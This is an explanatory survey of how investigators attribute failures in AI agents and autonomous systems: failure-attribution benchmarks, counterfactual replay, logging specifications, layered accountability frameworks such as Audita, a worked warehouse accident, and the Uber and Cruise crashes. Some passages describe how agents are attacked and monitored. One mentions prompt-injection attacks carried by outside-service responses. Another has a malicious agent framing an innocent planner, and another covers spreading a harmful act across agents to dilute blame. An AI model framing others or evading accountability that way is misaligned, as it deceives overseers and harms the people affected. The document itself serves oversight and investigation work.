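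Newer models are much better at identifying the step that caused a failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several with simple prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The highest accuracy was 52.4% on short logs, which average 9 steps, and 39.3% on long logs, which average 29. Judging by the percentages, they probably tested only 28 long logs, so small differences between models mean little.

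*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map how each step used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. The paper also tests this method on 300 text cases from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 12,326 failures. To create each failure, *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the step where the failure started is known.

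| Method | Benchmark | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best original method, 2025 | Who&When | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | Who&When, short logs | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | Who&When, long logs | 39.3% |
| GLM-5.2, whole log in one prompt | Who&When | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA | Who&When | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2, whole log in one prompt | Who&When Pro, text | 69.7% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA | Who&When Pro, text | 80.3% |

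GLM-5.2's accuracy depended more on the benchmark than on the method. With the same kind of prompt, it found 17.9% of the naturally occurring errors and 69.7% of the inserted ones. Inserted errors may be easier to notice, or their labels may be more reliable. Either way, an accident investigator could learn little about real failures from a vendor's claim of 80% accuracy on inserted errors.

Some methods have the model predict how the run would have gone if a step had been correct. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved step accuracy by at most 8.27% this way. Its method uses the correct final answer, which an investigator may not have. The paper also cites the original benchmark's finding that accuracy averaged about 15% on logs of 10 steps but fell almost to zero as logs approached 100 steps.

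Zheng and colleagues found signs that a model's internal activations contain more information about the faulty step than its answers do. They trained a simple classifier on a small model's activations to identify that step. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, because it learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not.

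### Checking the labels by running the agent again

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with a label, and the label itself may be wrong about the cause. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked labels by experiment. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent repeatedly from different points in each run, and measured how often it went on to succeed. If V(hₜ) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is:

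Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

The decisive step is the one that most reduces the chance of success. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the researchers could be confident that this chance stayed below 15%. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6. At step 6, in what looked like routine exploration, it searched for files and turned to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in none of 32 restarts from after that step.

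Four language models read the same 47 logs. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step, and at 66% of the steps they named, the measured chance of success did not fall. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of those 10 runs, but when the researchers checked 10 steps this annotator had labelled, the chance of success had not fallen at 5 of them either.

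The models tended to pick steps where an error became visible, such as an edit to the code. The most damaging step usually came earlier, while the agent was still reading files and settling on a wrong diagnosis. The point of no return came a median of six steps after that, so the step an investigator identifies will often depend on which of the two they look for.

The figure of 7 in 188 somewhat exaggerates the models' failure, because the decisive step is often hard to pinpoint. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success fell gradually over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. Their finding that most labelled steps showed no loss is stronger because they measured it directly, but with as few as 16 restarts on each side, they could have missed small losses.

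This method cannot locate a mistake that the agent always makes, because it compares a step with what the same agent usually does. The researchers excluded 28 of the 150 tasks because the agent failed all eight attempts at each, so no step could have turned success into failure. The method would also miss the error if a lending agent misread every self-employed applicant's income. To find that error, an investigator would have to compare the agent's behaviour with a declared standard or with a different system.

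### The argument for executed counterfactuals

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators cannot tell from a completed log what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. They say that anyone who blames part of an agent's history should restore the agent to that point, change only that part, and let it continue, or use an estimation method validated against such experiments.

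Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how counting failures can mislead. In a set of attacks on agents, 84.9% of unsafe actions followed malicious content in a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the test cases delivered the attack that way, so the first figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers could not establish whether these attacks were more or less dangerous than attacks through local files.

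They describe four kinds of change to an agent's history:

- repairing an earlier error
- attributing the same text to a different source
- substituting harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error.

In one experiment, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The model became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct them. A person reading only the original log could not have measured how much the source of a claim affected whether the model corrected it.

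A restored run also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored it from 24 points. The restored copies had identical hashes and behaved identically to each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. They diverged because the snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

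Comparing restored copies with each other would have missed this fault, as would checking the final results, which never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often an unaltered replay matches the original, which they call a replay certificate. They found no such certificate for Shah's tool, CausalFlow or several similar methods. Their own experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it does not show how much these mismatches distort conclusions about real agents.

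The argument is convincing for claims about causes, but it would be too strict as a condition for using logs at all. A log can show, without a replay, that an agent sent a payment without approval. A model can also read the log and suggest steps to test, but Shen and colleagues found that this helped little. Starting the search at the step one model chose reduced restarts per failure only from 276 to 255.

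### Why a faithful replay is difficult

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where they should always select the most likely word. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which running one prompt 1,000 times at this setting produced 80 different completions. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and first differed at the 103rd. This happened because the server groups requests into batches of varying size, which slightly changes the arithmetic. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 completions matched.

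An investigator who uses a company's hosted model usually has no control over its servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of four pairs of answers matched. On a system they ran themselves, all 34 calls matched. Even on such a system, according to Mahale, changing the graphics processor or software version can break the match, so a provider that upgrades its servers may no longer be able to replay earlier decisions exactly.

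Changing one step also changes the text that later steps receive, so the same random number may select a different word for reasons unrelated to the change under study. Mahale calculated how often two versions of a model would choose the same word if their probabilities differed by 0.18, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The best possible method achieves 82% agreement, while reusing the random number can achieve as little as 0.4% with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. These figures come from artificial distributions, and Mahale has not tested the methods on a language model.

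Tools can make replay unsafe as well as inaccurate. An investigator cannot repeat a bank transfer or resend an email to a customer just to see what would have happened. For this reason, Shah used only simulated tools. A simulated payment tool is safe, but someone has to decide what it returns, and a wrong guess could lead the agent to take steps it would never have taken.

The outside world also changes, so an agent that looks up the same credit file again may find different information. Even coding agents in sealed environments are not fully repeatable. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. The failures they analysed took an average of 331 restarts each, which may be reasonable after a fatal accident but not for every disputed refund.

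### What an agent's record would need for replay

Mahale worked backwards from these calculations to twelve requirements, R1 to R12, arranged in three cumulative levels. A record that meets R1 to R4 lets an investigator reconstruct the steps in order. Also meeting R5 to R9 lets the investigator change one step and replay the rest. R10 to R12 are meant to ensure that the resulting attribution can withstand a challenge.

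| Requirement | What the provider must record or arrange | Cost according to Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An identifier for the run, the order of its steps, and which earlier output each step used | Extra metadata |
| R2 | The type of each step, such as a model call, tool call or retrieval | Extra metadata |
| R3 | Each step's inputs and outputs, or a hash of them with the content kept elsewhere | Storage that grows with use |
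| R4 | A fixed, versioned rule for the outcome that does not call a model | Extra metadata |
| R5 | The key behind each random draw, derived only from the run, step and repetition numbers | Free at the design stage, impossible to add later |
| R6 | The probabilities from which the model drew its output | The most expensive requirement |
| R7 | The model version, serving software and hardware | Extra metadata |
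| R8 | Whether each tool has side effects, and whether it is safe to run again | Extra metadata |
| R9 | The outside information each tool read, and when | Storage that grows with use |
| R10 | Logs kept for as long as the technical documentation | A change of policy |
| R11 | One organisation responsible for the whole run, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds which part | A change of policy that no provider can make alone |
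| R12 | The direction of each effect, and how often a ratio of effects was undefined | Extra metadata |

R12 covers steps whose direct and indirect effects oppose each other. A retrieval might directly support approving a loan but also cause a later check to raise a warning. In one of Mahale's examples, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of 0.40 through later steps, for a total of 0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 gives 133%, which makes no sense as the share of the effect that passed through later steps. Providers should therefore report the two effects separately and state how often they could not calculate a share.

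R10 would have providers keep detailed logs for ten years, which could conflict with limits on storing personal data. Mahale did not analyse that conflict. R6 is easier to compromise on, because an investigator without it can still estimate how much of an effect passed through later steps, though less precisely.

Nobody has tested the specification in deployment, no provider has tried to comply with it, and Mahale inferred its costs without measuring them. A deployer that rents a hosted model would depend on the model's provider for R5, R6 and R7, so it would need to secure access to that information by contract before the agent makes its first decision.

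## Combining records, explanations and causal analysis in layers

An investigation into a single accident may need a protected record, a tested explanation and a causal analysis. Different teams usually build the tools for each, so the tools may not work together. The record may lack the settings that a replay needs, or an engineer may explain a component that had no effect on the outcome. Several researchers have therefore proposed layered systems in which each layer stores what the next one needs.

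### Why the order matters

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes how an error in the lowest layer can pass through every layer above it. For example, a delay in a bank's data might leave recent activity out of a customer's transaction history. The bank's fraud model then gives a payment a risk score of 0.62, instead of the 0.85 it would have given with the full history. Because 0.62 is below the threshold for review, the payment goes through.

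The record of this decision is complete and looks the same as the record of a harmless payment, so nobody suspects anything or opens a case file. A faithful explanation would attribute the low score to the lack of recent activity, and a replay from the stored inputs would produce 0.62 again. All the layers would be consistent with each other, but the bank would still have missed a fraud. Monitoring can catch some of these failures, such as many values suddenly dropping to zero, but it can miss errors that leave the overall statistics unchanged.

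Solozobov calls this a cascade of uncertainty and predicts that the damage to the evidence grows at each stage. The argument shows that later stages inherit the damage, but nobody has measured whether it grows. Later stages can also expose a faulty record. If an investigator replays a run exactly as recorded and gets a different result, something in the record must be wrong or missing. In the bank's case the replay would match, so only an outside source, such as the payment network's history, would reveal the error.

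### Layers for robots, organisations and risk decisions

TRACE, the robot framework in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, divides each decision among four layers:

- Perception turns sensor readings into objects, such as a pedestrian, and stores which sensors supported each detection.
- Belief infers what the sensors cannot measure directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked, and links each inference to the objects behind it.
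- Action stores the chosen command, the alternatives, the reason for the choice, and the conditions that would have led to a different one.
- Verification compares the intended movement with the actual one and writes the time-stamped record.

In one simulated case, the robot detected a worker 1.5 metres away, estimated the collision risk at 0.70 and stopped. An investigator can trace the stop back to a laser scan. According to the record, the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. But these conditions describe only the robot's decision rule and do not establish what would have happened to the worker if the robot had kept moving.

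Temel scores TRACE on three measures. Evidence traceability is the share of factors in a decision that a documented chain links to a sensor reading. Temporal continuity is the share of time for which the record has no gaps. Decision reconstructability is the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason. Over 500 simulated decision cycles, TRACE scored 98.6%, 99.0% and 98.1%.

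Some of these figures are inconsistent. Temel reports that an investigator could not fully reconstruct 23 of 500 decisions, which would give a score of 95.4%, not the reported 98.1%. The simulation deliberately cut off 2% of the reasons and lost 2.5% of the conditions for choosing differently. Those faults would prevent full reconstruction of about 22 decisions, so the count of 23 is probably right and the 98.1% too high. The continuity score also conflicts with the results for the five test scenarios, which average 99.8%. Because Temel chose how often each fault occurred, the scores mostly reflect those choices and are weak evidence about a real robot.

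The comparison with LIME and SHAP is even weaker, because Temel estimated their scores from a general analysis of what each method can do instead of running them both. No one has tested whether accident investigators find TRACE's reconstructions useful, either.

*LAAF* uses layers to divide responsibility among organisations. The bottom layer identifies the model and its training data, and the model's provider is responsible for it. The next layer covers the application, including its source documents, logs and the software that blocks prohibited outputs. The developer and the deployer are responsible for this layer. A professional reviews the output in the layer above. The top layer covers governance, audits and redress, and the deployer is responsible for it.

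For example, a doctor might ask a language model to summarise a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs. The hospital's record would identify the model version, the guideline behind each claim, the sentence the doctor rejected and why the doctor rejected it. If an audit later found that the system kept declining to answer the same kind of question, the hospital would change the system's configuration and document the change.

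Evidence passes up through these layers and authority passes down, but the deployer's authority stops at the model. A hospital can change its own review policy but cannot order the model's provider to change anything. It can only choose another model, negotiate a better contract or rely on regulation. According to *LAAF*, accountability most often breaks down at this boundary.

*LAAF* assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, which excludes most autonomous decision systems. An agent, for example, may send a payment before anyone can review it. The paper suggests that agents would need advance permission, limits on their actions and a way to undo those actions, but leaves the details to later work. It also concedes that a deployment could have every layer and still be unaccountable if people object to the decision rule itself.

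*LAAF* is a synthesis of 122 studies, and nobody has tested it in use. In a comparison with fourteen other frameworks and guidelines, it is the only one that fully meets all seven criteria, but the researchers who built it also chose the criteria and assigned the scores.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a framework that keeps journals of an agent's actions and decisions, and passes risky actions to a person for approval. The decision journals include the agent's reasoning, but the framework has no causal layer to test what difference a decision made. The paper's only example, an agent that answers customers' emails, illustrates the framework but does not evaluate it.

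Solozobov's design for risk decisions such as fraud checks has four parts: a diagnosis of how evidence fails, a format for the decision record, a measure of whether the stored evidence is sufficient, and monitoring for later decline. The last two do not require knowing whether the decisions were correct, which a bank may learn only months later or never. The record format has six groups of fields, covering the decision's context, logic, boundaries, quality, overrides and timing.

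Solozobov rated how many of the six groups different kinds of system fill without extra logging:

| System | Share of groups filled |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.83 |
| Machine-learned model combined with rules | 0.50 |
| Machine-learned model with a human reviewer | 0.17 |
| Several cooperating agents built on language models | 0.00 |

Combining a model with rules scores better than having a person review its output, because the rules contain the thresholds and reasons for escalating a case, while a reviewer's reasons may go unrecorded. For agents, extra logging could partly fill two of the groups, context and timing. Solozobov rates the other four as impossible to fill with current designs, because the information is hidden inside the models or does not exist in a recordable form. If partly filled groups earn half a point, agents score 0.17 and the ranking stays the same. Solozobov assigned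 all the ratings by analysis, without data from working systems.

Agents score badly because a decision may result from many delegated tasks, with the evidence scattered among agents and no clear owner. Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, its authority to act and what it passed on. These records would partly fill four of the six groups, but not logic or boundaries. The proposal also works only if every agent keeps these records, and a company that rents a commercial model usually cannot make the model do so.

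### Putting people and companies into the causal model

Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, propose drawing a causal model that includes people and companies before building a system. If no path in the model leads from a person to an outcome, that person cannot have caused it and cannot be accountable for it. However, causing an outcome is not enough to make someone accountable for it.

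Kacianka and Pretschner apply this to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. They compare designs in which the safety driver can take over at any time, can act only through Uber's software, or cannot influence the car at all. Uber's accountability is clearest when the driver has no influence. They observe that a manufacturer might still prefer to keep a driver, because it would then not be clearly accountable for the system's mistakes.

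The worked example also shows how much the model's result depends on the choice of variables. Volvo, which built the car, argued that its emergency braking would have prevented the crash if Uber had not switched it off. Kacianka and Pretschner's simplified model represents Uber with a single variable that both disables Volvo's emergency braking and makes Uber's software avoid the pedestrian. The modelled car therefore never hits anyone when Uber has disabled the emergency braking. A collision happens only if Volvo itself left the emergency braking off, which wrongly makes Volvo a cause. Giving Uber's two actions separate variables would fix this.

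A causal model can also justify keeping fewer records. To measure how Uber's software affected the car's path, an analyst has to separate the software's effect from that of the emergency brake, because Uber influenced both. Recording either Uber's setting or the state of the brake is enough for that calculation. But an investigator who later asks who switched off the brake would need both records, so designers should decide which questions the records must answer before they drop any fields.

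The Audita system (Du and Chen, 2026) goes further than these designs by linking a protected record to a causal test and then to a finding about duties.

| Design | Takes in | Puts out | Leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | One robot's sensor readings, beliefs and possible actions | A record linking each action to its evidence and alternatives | Whether the action caused the harm, and who must answer |
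| *LAAF* | Model documents, application logs, human reviews and policies | Named organisations and people for each layer | What caused a particular outcome, and how to handle actions that nobody reviews |
| Solozobov's chain | Decision records | A judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient and whether it is getting worse | Whether the inputs were true, and what caused the outcome |
| Kacianka and Pretschner's causal models | A model of people, companies and components | Who could have affected an outcome, and what to log | Whether the model is right, and what standard of conduct applied |
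| Audita | Signed messages, declared duties and a declared harmful outcome | Breaches of duty and degrees of responsibility | Whether the duties were good ones, and who should pay |

### How Audita reaches a finding

In Audita, every planner, robot controller and human supervisor signs the messages they send. Each message contains a command, references to the earlier messages it is based on, and the effect the sender intends, such as a vehicle moving at a certain speed. The system rejects commands that cite no earlier messages, and recipients acknowledge each delivery. A recorder seals the messages in a Merkle tree and publishes its root so the companies involved can all check the same record.

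The operator defines the harmful outcome as a condition that software can check, such as a person and a machine coming within half a metre of each other. Audita follows the citations back from that event to collect the messages that led to it. Harm that builds up gradually, such as a strain injury, is out of scope unless it crosses a defined threshold.

The citations are useful because they record the sender's own account of what it was acting on. But a language model's citations have the same weakness as its written reasoning, since it may cite a message that did not influence it or omit one that did. A replay can show that a cited message made no difference, but the analysis may miss an influential message that was not cited.

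The next step is to check whether each command took effect. Suppose two planners order a vehicle to speed up, but a safety lock blocks the second order. A log of the messages would look the same with or without the lock. Audita rules out the blocked order as a cause, though it still reports that planner if sending the order broke a rule.

Audita then grades the remaining causes:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

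X is a minimal set of messages whose removal prevents the outcome, W is any set of other messages that the analyst has to hold at their actual values, and the bars give the number of messages in each set. ρ is the degree of responsibility, the same measure as Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1). A required message that nobody sent can also be a cause. Each sender receives the highest degree of any cause that includes its messages. The degrees are not shares of the blame, so they need not add up to 1.

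Because redundant causes lower each other's grades, someone could try to escape blame by spreading a harmful act across many agents, which *HANSARD* calls attribution laundering. A lower grade does not weaken Audita's finding of breach, so Audita can still identify every agent that broke a rule.

Audita reports a cause only if replaying the incident without it makes the outcome disappear or become less likely by a set margin. The final report separately covers which duties each party had, which it breached, whether its conduct made a difference, and how serious the harm was. It can therefore show that someone broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or helped to cause the outcome without breaking any rule. Audita also labels any agent that only passed on someone else's command.

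### What Audita assumes and cannot establish

Audita's strongest guarantees depend on three conditions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly, with the same models, software and random numbers.
- The parties influence each other only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

The first condition excludes most hosted language models. For these, Audita repeats the replay many times and reports a confidence interval, along with how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones. The second condition is hard to meet in a warehouse, where one robot can affect another by leaving a crate in its way. When Du and Chen ran a simulation with 31% of the coordination moved outside the recorded channel, Audita failed to attribute 0.157 of the responsibility, though it never assigned too much to anyone.

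Holders of valid keys can still behave maliciously. A scheduling agent could send a dangerous command whenever it received a routine message from a certain planner, and cite that message as its reason. The resulting accident would not have happened without the planner's message, so a replay would correctly give the innocent planner a degree of responsibility of 1. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks of two kinds similar to this. The innocent agent's degree rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had not breached a duty.

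Du and Chen also prove a limit that they call the completeness barrier. An agent can follow every declared duty, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer that leads to harm, as when a medical system meets its required accuracy but misses one patient's tumour. Where such honest errors are possible, no test based only on the record can clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm, because the test would have to both clear and catch an agent that made an honest error. To catch every wrong answer, an auditor would need to know the right ones, which means being able to do the agents' work.

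A finding that nobody breached a duty is therefore only as reliable as the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the duty standard but kept the causal facts the same, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A provider or deployer that writes the duties largely decides in advance whom Audita can find at fault, so a forum should ask who wrote them and when.

### Testing the results

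Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. In each team, a planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. They introduced some faults deliberately. They scored each method by adding up the differences between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the correct ones, so a perfect method would score 0.

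| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model judging the log | 0.589 |
| Testing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers (the deployable version) | 0.159 |

These scores depend heavily on what counts as correct. Du and Chen calculated the correct degrees from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, including its rule that an agent without a breach is not culpable. When its duties were removed, Audita did no better than testing one step at a time, so the improvement comes from the part of the method that most closely matches how the correct degrees were calculated. A court applying strict liability, which does not require fault, would score the methods differently.

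The marking scheme also explains why the deployable version, which was not given the correct answers, did slightly better than the version that was. Honest errors do not count as breaches under the scheme, but the version with the answers judged solvers to be in breach for making them.

Audita's lead over Shapley values is modest, and Shapley values did better with the smallest model tested (0.041 against 0.111). The language-model judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. Newer models are much better at finding the faulty step in a log, so the gap might be smaller with a current judge.

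Du and Chen's other test, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a facility with several robots. Audita's error was zero on every type of accident. A separate program that applied the same definitions produced the correct answers, so the result shows that the software implements the theory correctly, not that a court or an injured worker would accept the theory. Du and Chen based the accidents on 42 public records of real ones, but none of those involved two causes that were each sufficient to cause the accident. They took that case from legal and philosophical writing.

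The results that depend least on the theory are more persuasive. In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed nobody, while language-model judges named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In a tampering test, forged messages led to a finding against an innocent party in all 450 attempts when the record was unsigned, but had no effect when it was signed.

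Audita has not yet been used on physical robots, and it must be able to rerun an incident. On the 184 fixed logs of the Who&When benchmark, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges. Incidents with many possible causes are also slow to analyse, because each additional one roughly doubles the time. An analysis with 14 possible causes took 62 seconds, and at that rate one with 20 would take more than an hour.

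### One warehouse accident through all the layers

In the following invented accident, two software planners control a driverless vehicle, and a supervising agent can stop it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The order planner doubles the vehicle's speed to 1.6 metres per second because an order is late |
| 14:02:11 | The traffic planner sets the same speed to clear a queue |
| 14:02:14 | A ceiling sensor reports a person entering the crossing ahead |
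| 14:02:15 | The supervising agent's deadline for ordering a halt passes |
| 14:02:18 | The vehicle hits the worker and breaks their ankle |

A stack of pallets hid the worker from the vehicle's own sensors. Both planners' commands complied with the aisle's speed limit of 2 metres per second. The supervising agent must order a halt within one second of any report of a person in the crossing.

A record like TRACE's would show what the vehicle detected and why it kept going, but the investigators also need the messages from the planners, the ceiling sensor and the supervising agent. Signatures and the published root protect these messages from later changes, but they don't guarantee that the times are right. If the sensor's clock were four seconds fast, its report would be stamped 14:02:18, the moment of the collision. The supervising agent would then appear to have broken no rule and had no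 chance to prevent the injury. The agent's acknowledgement of the report, stamped 14:02:14, would expose the error.

With the times confirmed, the investigators replay the accident in a simulator:

| Order planner's command | Traffic planner's command | Halt | Does the vehicle hit the worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Sent | Not sent | Yes (what happened) |
| Removed | Sent | Not sent | Yes |
| Sent | Removed | Not sent | Yes |
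| Removed | Removed | Not sent | No |
| Sent | Sent | Sent on time | No |

Testing one command at a time would wrongly clear both planners, because the injury would have been prevented only if both commands were removed. Each planner's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2. A halt by the supervising agent would have prevented the injury on its own, so that agent's degree is 1.

| Party | Duty | Breach | Degree of responsibility |
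|---|---|---|---|
| Order planner | Stay within the speed limit | No | 1/2 |
| Traffic planner | Stay within the speed limit | No | 1/2 |
| Supervising agent | Order a halt within one second | Yes | 1 |

If someone had deleted the traffic planner's command from the record, the acknowledgement of its delivery would show that a message was missing. Audita would then report the order planner's degree as a range from 1/2 to 1, because it could no longer rule out that the order planner's command was the only command. The finding against the supervising agent would not change.

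None of this explains why the supervising agent failed to order a halt. The agent had written in its reasoning that the person was already leaving the crossing. The investigators rerun its model with the person walking towards the vehicle instead, and the model still does not order a halt. They then restore the original report and switch off a maintenance setting, and the model orders a halt in all 20 reruns. A technician had turned the setting on for a repair the day before, and nobody had turned it off.

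This explanation extends the inquiry to people and companies. A causal model like Kacianka and Pretschner's would include the technician, the manager who had no procedure for ending maintenance, and the provider whose software let the setting suppress halts. A deployer following *LAAF* would already have named someone responsible for changes to the settings. Only people and organisations can be held accountable for the supervising agent's breach of duty.

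The wording of the duty matters too. If the deployer had declared that the supervising agent need not order halts during maintenance, the same facts would have involved no breach of duty by any component. A labour inspector would then want to know who had approved that exception and whether workers were allowed in the aisle while it applied.

The deployer also has evidence about the whole fleet. To measure how much time speed increases saved, it had blocked them on a randomly chosen half of 80,000 vehicle crossings over six months. There were 24 near misses on the 40,000 crossings where it allowed speed increases, and 10 on the other 40,000. Speed increases therefore caused about 3.5 extra near misses per 10,000 crossings, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 6.4.

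This estimate doesn't change either planner's degree of responsibility, which depends on what happened at this crossing. If the fleet-wide effect had been zero, the two commands would still have helped cause this injury. But the estimate is a good reason to question the speed limit, which the accident analysis had taken as given. Both planners stayed within a limit that allowed more than twice as many near misses, and the deployer had the figures that showed this.

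## Investigating an incident

The investigators in the warehouse example had signed messages, a simulator that could rerun the accident and a written list of duties. Real investigators rarely have all three. They often depend on the company under investigation for evidence, and they have to start collecting it before they know which records will matter.

### Seven steps and how they go wrong

1. Preserve the system and its records. Investigators copy the logs, sensor data, settings and software, store a hash of each copy, and ask suppliers to suspend routine deletion. Staff can ruin this step by restarting or updating the system to get back to work, which Article 73 of the AI Act restricts only for providers. Investigators also need a copy of the model that still runs, because they cannot replay a decision from logs alone.

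2. Fix the timeline. Two logs seldom have identical clocks, so investigators look for events that appear in both and work out the difference. A timeline can also start too late. In the warehouse, one that began with the order planner's command would have left out the maintenance setting that a technician had turned on the day before.

3. Verify the records. Besides checking hashes and signatures, investigators can take a random sample of events from one source and count how many appear in another. They may be tempted to skip this when a company hands over a well-organised file, but someone at the company decided what to put in it.

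4. Reconstruct what the system perceived and chose. This means working from the stored inputs and the software's own classifications, and listing the options it had at the time. Investigators who rely on video can go wrong in both directions, because a camera may miss what a radar detected, and a person may recognise an object that the software did not.

5. Form and test causal hypotheses. Investigators should write down several explanations, and what each one predicts, before they replay anything. With only one explanation in mind, they can easily stop at the last person who could have prevented the harm.

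6. Compare conduct with declared duties. The relevant duties are those in force on the day, including the duties of the people who designed, configured and supervised the system. If nobody had declared a duty, investigators may invent one with hindsight.

7. Report what cannot be determined. A finding of "no sign of tampering" means little unless the report also explains how likely the search was to detect tampering.

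Investigators may have to go back a step, for example when an unaltered replay doesn't match the original run.

### The perception data from Tempe

The investigation of the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 showed the value of the fourth step. Within days, the police chief of Tempe, Arizona, watched the car's video and said the crash would have been difficult to avoid, whoever was driving. The car had also stored what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted those detections. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used this data to reach a different conclusion.

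According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Each change made the software discard its data on her previous movements, so it had to start predicting her path again. Rappler reports that the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

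The car had enough time to stop. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* gives the car's speed at first detection as 43 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs less than 30 metres to stop once its brakes are fully on. The NTSB traced the failure to a design decision made long before that evening. The system had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

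About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Also by design, it suppressed hard braking to avoid erratic behaviour, and it sounded an alert for the operator. Immediate hard braking from 43 miles per hour would not have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 miles per hour. That figure assumes the brakes reached full strength at once, so the actual reduction would have been smaller.

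The NTSB's preliminary report had put these two moments at about 6 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The corrections were small, but they show why investigators should be prepared to revise a timeline.

To explain why the operator did not brake, investigators needed evidence beyond the perception data. A camera facing the driver's seat had recorded the operator repeatedly looking down, and other records showed a television programme streaming to the operator's phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the agency found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The agency also found that Uber had not done enough about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually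 works.

Uber told the NTSB that its newer software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This counterfactual is useful because it suggests that a different design would have prevented her death, but it came from the company with the most to gain from showing that it had fixed the problem.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, so the criminal case covered only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so its findings about Uber and the company's regulators carried no penalty. NHTSA (2020), the US road safety regulator, replied to the NTSB's recommendations in March 2020 but did not have to adopt them.

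### Crash data that others did not see

In the Cruise case, the company had the important evidence and regulators did not. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the car's data, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so started the pull-over manoeuvre its designers had intended for minor collisions.

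Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Staff also met regulators and played a video that showed the dragging, but did not point it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that staff had meant for regulators to learn of the dragging from the video, and that connection problems had interrupted playback. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, the month of the crash.

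In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, it also admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Because the offence was the false report, prosecutors did not have to prove that the car had broken any rule. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it would still have had to answer for the injury, but not for misleading the investigators.

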